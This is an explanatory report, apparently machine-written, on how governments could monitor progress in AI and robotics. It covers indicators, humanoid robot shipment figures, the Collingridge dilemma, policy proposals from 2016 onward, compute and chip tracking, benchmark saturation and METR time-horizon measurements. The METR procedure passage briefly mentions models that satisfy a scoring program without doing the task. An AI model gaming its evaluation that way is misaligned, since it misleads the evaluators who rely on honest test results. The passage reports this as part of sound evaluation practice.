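# Monitoring the pace of progress in robotics and AI: how it can be done and what it can achieve for governance

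## What it means to monitor technological progress

Monitoring technological progress means using the same measures over time to track how fast a technology is improving and spreading. Proponents of monitoring robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to notice important changes early enough to respond. The idea comes from fields where governments already work this way. Statistical offices collect prices every month and publish an inflation rate, which central banks consider when setting interest rates. Road agencies count vehicles before deciding where to widen a motorway.

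Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a task. Monitoring is repeating a measurement over time so that people can see change and act on it. For example, an economist can record grocery prices in one trip to the shops, but has to check the prices of the same items again the next month to measure inflation.

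In 2018 the Gender Shades research project audited commercial face recognition systems from several companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and also found large demographic differences. Each audit measured the systems at one point in time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, which would let a regulator see which systems were falling short of a standard and whether the gaps were closing.

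California already does something close to this with driverless taxis. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's third-quarter figures to report that the robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far. Identifying the busiest month requires the same count for earlier months. The choice of count also matters, because nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drove were without a passenger. An official who tracked miles instead of rides would therefore overestimate public use of the service.

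### Four meanings of "progress"

Two people can disagree about how fast AI is progressing while looking at quite different things. At least four are in play:

- Growth in inputs, meaning the money, people, data and compute that go into a technology. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems.
- Growth in capability, meaning what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one system with another.
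- Growth in use: how many people and firms have put the technology to work, and on what.
- Effects on society, such as changes in wages, output, accidents or crime.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up, describes a similar sequence for the economy, from the technology itself to access, adoption, diffusion across firms and countries, and finally economic outcomes. Delays can occur at every step. A company with access to a model through a cloud service gains nothing until it has trained staff, put its data in order and changed how it works. There is therefore little reason to expect economic outcomes to grow at the same rate as the technology.

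Humanoid robots are a good example. Investors have been eager, and Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a rush of humanoid makers towards the stock market, which Chinese regulators have slowed. Shipments have also risen. According to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *人形機器人出貨量成長三倍，但不到15%真正用於工廠生產* (2026), the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. But in sales data from another firm, Gasgoo, production work accounted for below 15%, compared with about 35% for entertainment and shows and about 20% for research and data collection.

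Together, those figures imply that fewer than 2,900 humanoids went into production work in half a year. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds installed in factories in 2025, and the number in operation rose 9% to 5 million (*Press Releases*, 2026). Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled while the mature factory robot industry grew steadily, so two accurate accounts of the pace of progress can differ depending on which robots they track.

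Measures of progress in AI software diverge in the same way, though it has far more users. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in the first half of 2026. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. But aggregate productivity has barely changed. The panel explains this with the productivity J-curve, in which firms first have to spend on skills, data and reorganisation, and the extra output comes later.

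The evidence on how AI affects jobs is conflicting. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this difference as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may well be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so some of the difference could come from which workers the researchers counted.

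The benchmark scores come from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They therefore reflect the performance of the best system tested, which may be well ahead of the one a typical office has installed.

### Indicators and what they stand in for

All these figures are indicators, meaning numbers or ratings that stand in for something harder to observe. People can disagree about an indicator even when the thing behind it sounds easy to count, as with humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the 19,100 with another global count, of more than 22,000, from Counterpoint Research, and with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000. The day before, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, had reported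 a figure above 40,000 from another Chinese industry body. That body and Smart Analytics Global agree that China has about 97% of the market, but their estimates of the market's size differ by a factor of two.

Some of the difference may come from definitions. Part of the supply goes to dealers' stock, affiliated companies or government showcases, as 台灣產經新聞網 notes, so whoever does the counting has to decide whether a robot in a warehouse has "shipped". Phyllis Wang, an analyst at the bank UBS, suggests watching instead whether industrial customers who bought early order more. Wang calls this a leading indicator, meaning that it changes before real mass production begins. A repeat order is also harder to explain by curiosity or a subsidy than a first order is.

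### Where robotics and AI overlap

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. The definition includes self-driving cars, drones and factory arms, and it does not require AI. Tele-operated surgical robots, which a surgeon steers by hand, and early robotic vacuum cleaners work without AI. ChatGPT is AI but not a robot, because it has no body. Robotics and AI overlap in machines such as newer robotic vacuum cleaners, which use AI to interpret sensor data and choose what to do.

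Progress in AI does not automatically carry over to robotics, and the Stanford review attributes much of this to data. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from text already on the internet. The largest collections for training robots hold about a million episodes, each a full record of what the robot saw, did and achieved in one attempt at a task. An episode contains much more than a token, so the raw numbers exaggerate the gap. Still, somebody has to produce each episode with real equipment in real time, which is slow and expensive. Simulation is cheaper but tends to miss the messiness of physical settings, and engineers need plenty of real-world data to calibrate it.

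Testing faces much the same constraint. A laboratory can put thousands of questions to copies of a language model at once. A robot has to do its task in real time, using hardware that wears out, with people standing by in case it fails. The Chinese electronics maker Longcheer spent about four months fitting one humanoid model into a production line before the robot had logged 140 hours of continuous running. Evidence about robots will therefore usually be thinner than evidence about software, and will take longer to collect. Robots are at least physical objects that somebody can in principle count, although the humanoid figures show the risk of relying too much on such counts.

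### The timing problem

Good information can still come too late. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as the book puts it in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the loss of control to users and institutions that have by then adapted their behaviour to the technology, and to groups with an interest in keeping it going.

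In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described what it calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to ...", according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the mechanism is somewhat different. Collingridge's dilemma would arise even with a slow technology, because people come to depend on it. The panel's arises because AI develops faster than evidence about it can be gathered, so a careful study may describe systems that developers have already replaced. Faster measurement directly addresses the panel's problem, but it helps with Collingridge's only if someone uses the earlier warning before people depend on the technology.

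Acting early has its own risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier assessment that also describes an evidence dilemma, warns that measures governments introduce before there is clear evidence of a risk may not work. A government that responds to every alarming indicator will make some mistakes. One purpose of monitoring is to make such mistakes less likely, since a trend over several years is a better basis for a decision than one startling result.

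Collingridge thought societies had to do more than monitor technology. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce the book's advice to monitoring, constantly searching for error and favoring technologies that are easy to correct. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they would not depend on any one technology, and to manage how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure as signs that mistakes would be slow and expensive to fix. His case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

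Some parts of AI fit that list better than others. Data centres are expensive and specialised, but a model that runs on its developer's own servers is much easier to correct, since the developer can alter or withdraw it. That option disappears once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. What monitoring can achieve therefore depends on the kind of system that has the problem.

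Genus and Stirling discuss the objection that the dilemma treats technology and society as separate and leaves only two moments for intervention, one early and one late. In practice, knowledge builds up while designers and users are still working out what a technology is for. The case for monitoring depends on something like this being true, because if officials never had useful knowledge while they could still act on it, a better record of progress would mainly be of historical interest.

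### From a measurement to an action

Monitoring makes a difference only if people complete five steps in order: measure, interpret, report, decide and act. The panel's example of anticipatory aid for food crises illustrates all five. Monitoring systems collect weather data, satellite images and information on crops. Analysts use these to forecast food shortages and pass the forecast on. A bad enough forecast triggers cash or food aid, which reaches households before they start to skip meals or sell what they own. The panel cites evidence from 12 countries suggesting that this can improve diets and make access to food more stable. Automation can also cut reporting time from weeks or months to hours, though the panel adds that lasting results depend on building such schemes into national institutions.

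The trigger in such a scheme is a threshold, the value of an indicator at which a stated action is due. Setting it in advance avoids an argument during an emergency, but any error in the threshold carries over into the policy. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of one dominant expert on lead came to determine the safe exposure limit, which was wrong.

With AI the chain can break at any step. A high benchmark score may mean that a model memorised the answers during training, so someone has to interpret the score before anyone relies on it. Reports can be slow. The robotics federation published its figures for 2025 on 24 September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves, partly to bring the people who measure closer to the people who make policy. Some leading developers do decide to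 hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that the developers set those thresholds themselves and that no outsider verifies them. The panel's own mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so its work ends with the report and governments have to take the last two steps.

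## The case for monitoring and the objections to it

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI, and four months later the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics. All three wanted public bodies to monitor the technology, but only the White House asked officials to watch for signs that AI itself was about to become much more capable.

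### The official calls of 2016 and 2017

The White House report is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, and its AI subcommittee was already responsible for monitoring. The report recommends that this subcommittee "monitor developments in AI" and brief senior officials regularly, "especially with regard to milestones". It also recommends that the government monitor AI in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed of their general progress, including the likelihood of reaching milestones soon. It recommends public reporting less firmly, as something the subcommittee "should consider" "when appropriate".

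A milestone here means an event that represents or foreshadows a large leap in capability. Government staff had asked researchers which events would show that general AI, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was getting close. Some named success at loosely defined tasks, such as a robot doing all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person could. Others looked for a single method that could do work previously requiring several, or for solutions to specific technical problems. The problem researchers cited most was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

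Chatbots have been able to do all of that for years, and people still disagree about whether general AI has arrived. A milestone is of little use to a government that has not decided how to respond when developers reach it, and the council's recommendations do not specify a response. The officials who introduced the report thought general AI was very unlikely within 20 years. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quotes the report's conclusion that long-term concerns about superintelligent systems "should have little impact on current policy".

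The British inquiry began because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) complains, much as Collingridge did, that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to have much influence on them. The committee called for "ongoing monitoring" of ethical issues such as bias, privacy, safety and the transparency of automated decisions. It wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London, to draw up principles and advise on regulation, but it did not propose that the commission track the speed of progress. When the government replied in January 2017, the two leaders of a data governance project at the Royal Society (2017) and the British Academy welcomed its "signal that it will draw on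 expertise".

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) set out the most extensive system for monitoring. It proposed a register for those categories of advanced robot that need one, and a yearly report to Parliament on the latest developments. It also asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "consider" a European agency whose staff would monitor how people use robots, and to track more closely which kinds of job robots were creating and destroying. Members had figures showing that robot sales had grown by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014, and that annual patent filings in robotics had tripled in a decade. Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but according to Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, the Commission had no obligation to follow it.

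### The argument for government capacity

Four years later, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, made a fuller case for the idea. They base their recommendation on three claims about the world.

Whittlestone and Clark claim that governments lack detailed and timely information about AI. As evidence, they list developments that surprised officials, including the spread of commercial face recognition, software for faking video, and recommendation systems that may radicalise users. Governments usually learn about AI by calling experts together, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too slow and ad hoc. They accept that a one-off meeting is sometimes the best method, but argue that without continuous monitoring officials may not notice when they need one.

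Supporters of monitoring also argue that the field already produces usable data. Researchers compare their systems on shared benchmarks and post their papers online for free, so anyone can count papers by topic or estimate how much compute a system needed. By one count, 31.7% of the AI papers posted to a major preprint server in 2020 were about computer vision. Supporters concede that robotics is harder to evaluate.

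These two claims are in some tension. If the papers on face recognition were public for years, officials could have read them, and their late reaction may have come from a lack of interest or legal power. Whittlestone and Clark can answer that reading thousands of papers is a job that governments employed nobody to do. That is a good answer to the lack of interest, but monitoring does not help a government that has no power to act on what its staff find.

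Whittlestone and Clark also claim that some aspects of progress are predictable. They point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall smoothly as its developers use more compute and data, and to Moore's law, which let planners estimate years ahead how much computing a given sum would buy. The National Science and Technology Council was more doubtful, citing a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin toss. The two positions are compatible, since Whittlestone and Clark are mostly concerned with the next two to five years. Scaling laws can suggest when a better model will arrive, but they don't show policymakers which new things it will be able to do.

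From all this Whittlestone and Clark conclude that governments should build the capacity to measure and monitor AI themselves. Besides staying close to policymakers, in-house teams would in their view give the civil service people who understand the technology and reduce its dependence on outsiders. Universities and companies could still do some of the work, provided that governments set the objectives and keep the core data. They name six uses for the results:

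- Checking that AI products comply with regulation. Developers keep updating their systems, so one that passed last year may fail now.
- Ranking products by fairness or energy use, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances, so that companies compete to score well.
- Setting common standards for assessing the impact of AI systems, because companies might otherwise "mark their own work".
- Comparing countries' strengths in AI.
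- Directing research money, for example to a field that is advancing quickly but attracts few researchers, or to one that produces many papers and little progress.
- Early warning of risks and opportunities, for example by noticing which companies are using very large amounts of compute.

Compliance checks, rankings and impact standards deal mainly with products already on sale, and would be worth having even if AI stopped improving. So someone sceptical of early warning can still accept much of the proposal. Whittlestone and Clark worried about a different failure, in which a government sets up a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each answering a question that a particular policymaker had asked.

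### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not adopt the proposal, companies would deploy AI that harmed third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond. They expected the gap in knowledge between companies and governments to widen, so that new products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected others to do the monitoring instead, most likely privately funded bodies with narrow commercial aims.

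Governments have since done some monitoring, so the condition holds only in part. It clearly still held in Britain in July 2023. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, found in *Keeping an eye on AI* that the government lacked the infrastructure to track AI effectively. The institute also supplies much of the evidence for judging the predictions.

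The prediction about knowledge has proved the most accurate. In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI published a technical report on its model GPT-4 that left out the model's size, the hardware, the compute used in training and how the company had built the training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The National Science and Technology Council had warned in 2016 that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to estimate compute from published papers, which is much harder when the papers leave it out.

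The AI rules adopted since Whittlestone and Clark wrote in 2021 may be better described as uninformed than as hurried. The EU had already proposed its AI Act by then, and the member states endorsed it only in 2024. American rules for federal agencies' own use of AI did come quickly, about five months after a presidential order of October 2023. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, criticises both sets of rules for assuming that developers know what risks their systems pose.

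The Ada Lovelace Institute describes seven monitoring projects that filled the gap. Venture capitalists ran two of them, and the institute warns that their perspective as investors may skew the findings. Non-profit groups ran another two, and the rest belonged to a university, a forecasting company with a public-benefit charter and the European Commission. Most of the projects, then, did not serve narrow commercial interests. A more common weakness was that they depended on volunteers, short-lived funding or whatever companies chose to publish.

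The prediction about harm is the hardest to check because it requires a reliable count of harms. The main public database drew on news stories and readers' submissions, which over-represent spectacular failures. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed that governments count harms themselves.

### From public data to inspection

The more developers keep to themselves, the less a government can learn from public sources. Whittlestone and Clark said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property, and that officials should see what an ordinary customer could see. Two years later the Ada Lovelace Institute went considerably further, proposing that the British government ask leading developers to report when they begin large training runs, and that it collect data on compute use. If companies would not share information voluntarily, the law could require them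 to disclose it for systems above a certain threshold of risk.

The institute accepts that companies can have good reasons for secrecy, such as slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. But it argues that an elected government should decide which information is too hazardous to share, a decision companies now make themselves. This seems right, although a government that collects sensitive details about powerful models also becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them.

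Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, makes the most demanding version of the case in *The Closing Window* (2026). The paper asks what governments would need in place to restrain AI development if they one day decided to. They would need to ban training runs above a compute threshold, and to enforce the ban they would need to know where the chips are. A treaty cannot bring chips under supervision if they have already been smuggled into hidden facilities, so governments have to start tracking chips before they restrain development.

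Part of the reason for the hurry is that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but a cluster of just a few can run the finished model. The weights of a large openly published model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. No government could convince a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would be far easier than containing one afterwards.

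A compute threshold also goes out of date. The estimates Barnett collects suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs exactly the permitted maximum today, then in two years developers could train an equally capable one with a ninth of that compute on the low estimate, or 1/3,600 of it on the high one. To keep the threshold tied to the same level of capability, regulators would have to keep measuring efficiency and lowering the limit, and the range of estimates shows how poorly anyone can measure efficiency now.

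Barnett wants governments to require reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips so that they can tell when restraint is needed. The reporting would focus particularly on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. Further options include interviewing staff and permanently stationing inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Proposals made ten years earlier had called for voluntary updates.

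Barnett acknowledges that no reliable indicator precedes a point of no return, so a government that waits for a clear signal may wait too long. This weakens the case for monitoring as an alarm, but it weakens the case for tracking chips much less, because a register of chips makes restraint possible whatever finally persuades a government to act. The register has some value even for people who do not share Barnett's fears, since it makes sense to keep an option open if there is a reasonable chance of wanting it later. However, people who think catastrophe very unlikely will not want to pay much for it.

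### Races between countries

Figures that show one country gaining on another could lead both to speed up development. Whittlestone and Clark, who advocate monitoring, give this worry some support. They suggest that national comparisons could help a country maintain its lead, and that a spike in research on AI for cyberattacks might prompt a government to spend more on defence. A rival government would presumably notice the new spending and respond to it.

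The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that governments can avoid competing unnecessarily if they know how close other countries are to deploying a powerful system. This works when a rival turns out to be further behind than people feared. If the rival is close, accurate information may well intensify the race, and the institute's reply does not cover that case.

Part of the problem comes from publishing the figures, and governments can collect them without publishing them all. They could keep the most sensitive ones confidential or exchange them privately. Barnett recommends that the United States and China share the locations of major data centres and updates on internal capabilities, partly to prepare for later verification. The precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But those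 inspections checked compliance with limits that both sides had agreed to. Countries that exchange data on AI without such limits would be relying on the information alone to restrain them, and it may not be enough.

### Delay and capture

Monitoring is cheaper and less controversial than regulation, so a government can use it to look busy. The early official documents are open to this suspicion. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged it too soon for sector-wide rules and recommended scrutiny in the meantime. Rob Buckingham, a robotics expert who gave evidence, offered a respectable reason for waiting when he argued that regulators should apply rules once they had more information about the problems. But governments can easily let even modest commitments lapse. The committee recorded that ministers promised a leadership council for robotics in March 2015 and had not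 set one up by the time of its inquiry.

The usual remedy is to connect each measurement to a decision. Whittlestone and Clark try to do this with pilot projects for named policymakers, which makes it more likely that someone will read the results but does not oblige anyone to act. A threshold would be a firmer commitment. Barnett avoids the problem by recommending that measures such as chip tracking begin immediately, without waiting for evidence of danger. The objection cannot be settled by argument alone, because whether monitoring has led to decisions is an empirical question.

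Another worry is that the industry will end up controlling the monitors. Companies know the most about their systems, can pay the best salaries, and have a great deal to lose from an unfavourable finding. They can also influence the politics around monitoring. Barnett describes AI companies lobbying against current attempts at regulation, and a reported case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Clark works at Anthropic, so readers have reason to examine the 2021 proposal closely too, although an author serving the industry's interests would be unlikely to include its warning about companies evaluating their own work.

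Public ownership of monitoring, which Whittlestone and Clark recommend, protects it from capture by funders. It helps less when officials still depend on companies for information, as they would under the White House's plan for industry to keep the government updated. Legal powers do more to reduce that dependence. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a survey in which auditors of algorithms almost unanimously named two main obstacles: companies were unwilling to be audited, and auditors had weak enforcement powers. Non-disclosure agreements also often stopped them from publishing their findings. A regulator with a statutory right to inspect could overcome all three problems. Whistleblowers can also provide information that doesn't depend on a company's own account. The institute discusses paying them, but British financial regulators said in 2014 that there was no empirical evidence yet that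 rewards produced more or better disclosures.

### Costs to small firms

A start-up may have to take engineers off their work to fill in forms that a large company can hire people to complete. The trade body techUK told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that regulating too much too early could stifle innovation. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that standard documents describing each model and its data would mean more work for developers.

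One form of relief is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary exemptions from the rules. Start-ups get early advice, and officials see products before they reach the market. Sandboxes also move much of the cost to the regulator. Even in rich countries, a sandbox typically takes at least six months to develop, and almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for a UN-backed study said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. If most participants are start-ups, officials may learn little about the largest companies, which matter most for the pace of AI.

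Exempting small firms is simpler. They cannot train a model on 10,000 GPUs, so a duty to report such training runs would not affect most start-ups. The objection is therefore stronger against paperwork for every AI product than against monitoring at the frontier. But if regulators keep lowering a compute threshold to match better algorithms, as Barnett says they may have to, it will eventually cover firms with much smaller budgets. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, which would make chips easier to track but leave small firms dependent on large ones.

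### Whether regulators can judge a frontier technology

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. Howell, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI makes this worse because even the developers are still finding out what their systems can do. Requiring companies to disclose what they know cannot give regulators facts that the companies have not yet discovered.

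The essay draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, as insurers do with house fires, and uncertainty, which they can't. Howell counts 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's AI Act and finds that it mentions only legal uncertainty. Both the European and the American rules require organisations to write risk management plans and name the people responsible. These documents are easy to audit but may give little indication of how an AI system will behave in a new situation. Regulators will also struggle to find staff, because AI developers want to hire the same people.

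This is a serious objection to regulation by paperwork, but it applies less directly to monitoring, which can include tests that regulators run themselves and reports of what happens after release. These can reveal things the developer did not know. They can also help officials learn of surprises sooner, though they cannot give a probability for an event that nobody has thought of. Nobody needs to judge the whole technology at once, either. The Ada Lovelace Institute would leave much of the interpretation to regulators who already know a sector, so the bodies that oversee medicines and hospitals would examine AI for diagnosing patients.

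Howell still sees a role for oversight, and calls for officials who understand the industries that use AI and have experience of making decisions with little solid information. Barnett also thinks that the field understands AI too poorly to set clear limits, and that benchmark results are hard to translate into levels of risk, but concludes that governments should therefore act early. The choice between experienced judgement and early precaution depends mostly on how bad the surprises could be. Officials can learn as they go if they can correct a mistake after it happens, but otherwise even very good judgement may come too late.

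## Tests of what AI systems can do

Tests supply most of the evidence on how fast AI capability is growing. Developers publish scores with nearly every new model, and outside groups run their own tests. Turning the scores into a rate of progress takes some work, because most tests stop being informative within a few years.

### Why benchmarks wear out

A model that solves 60 of the 200 problems in a benchmark scores 30%. If the best model a year later scores 50% on the same problems, either models have improved or their developers have seen the questions.

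Scores on these tests cannot exceed 100%, and the best models now come close to that even on tests that researchers designed to be very hard. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Even a much better model could gain only two points on that tier of FrontierMath and none on ExploitBench. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer shows how they differ or whether progress has stopped or sped up.

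Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. This is a serious problem for monitoring, which depends on repeating the same measurement. Officials who began tracking FrontierMath in January 2025 would already need a replacement, and scores on the new test would not be comparable with the old ones. Price statisticians face a similar problem when shoppers stop buying a product in the index, and they solve it by pricing both the old product and its replacement for a while. AI researchers have tried grading tasks by how long they take people and linking many benchmarks on one scale.

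### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. They wanted a measure that would work for models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, which no single benchmark could compare. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

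1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Each model attempts the same tasks, six times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff then review suspicious runs, in which a model may have satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.
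3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation for the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b.

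Suppose a model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with time in minutes. Then a/b is 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or a little over two hours. The curve also gives the success rate for other lengths:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 35% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 14% |

The same model's time horizon at an 80% success rate is only 26 minutes, so quoting a time horizon without the success rate can mislead readers by a factor of five.

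A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

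### What the time horizon has shown

Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR also extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where it found similar exponential trends but widely different horizons. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

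In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

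The enlarged set became too easy almost immediately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes it as "nearly saturated". To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR had few. METR had also timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

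METR's next estimate, in March 2026, was somewhat more precise but still very uncertain. It put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*), so the top of that interval is well beyond anything METR had tested. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

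METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A rough calculation supports the faster rate. If o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 had doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached only about 12 hours by November 2026, compared with about 40 hours in a working week. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between.

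### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

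An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would have underestimated both the latest horizons and the growth rate.

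Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, raise a different problem after reanalysing METR's 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task is barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder.

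Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their curve is close to METR's outside the flat stretch. But if they are right, each doubling since models passed 30 minutes represents more improvement than most of the doublings just before it, which the doubling time alone does not show.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

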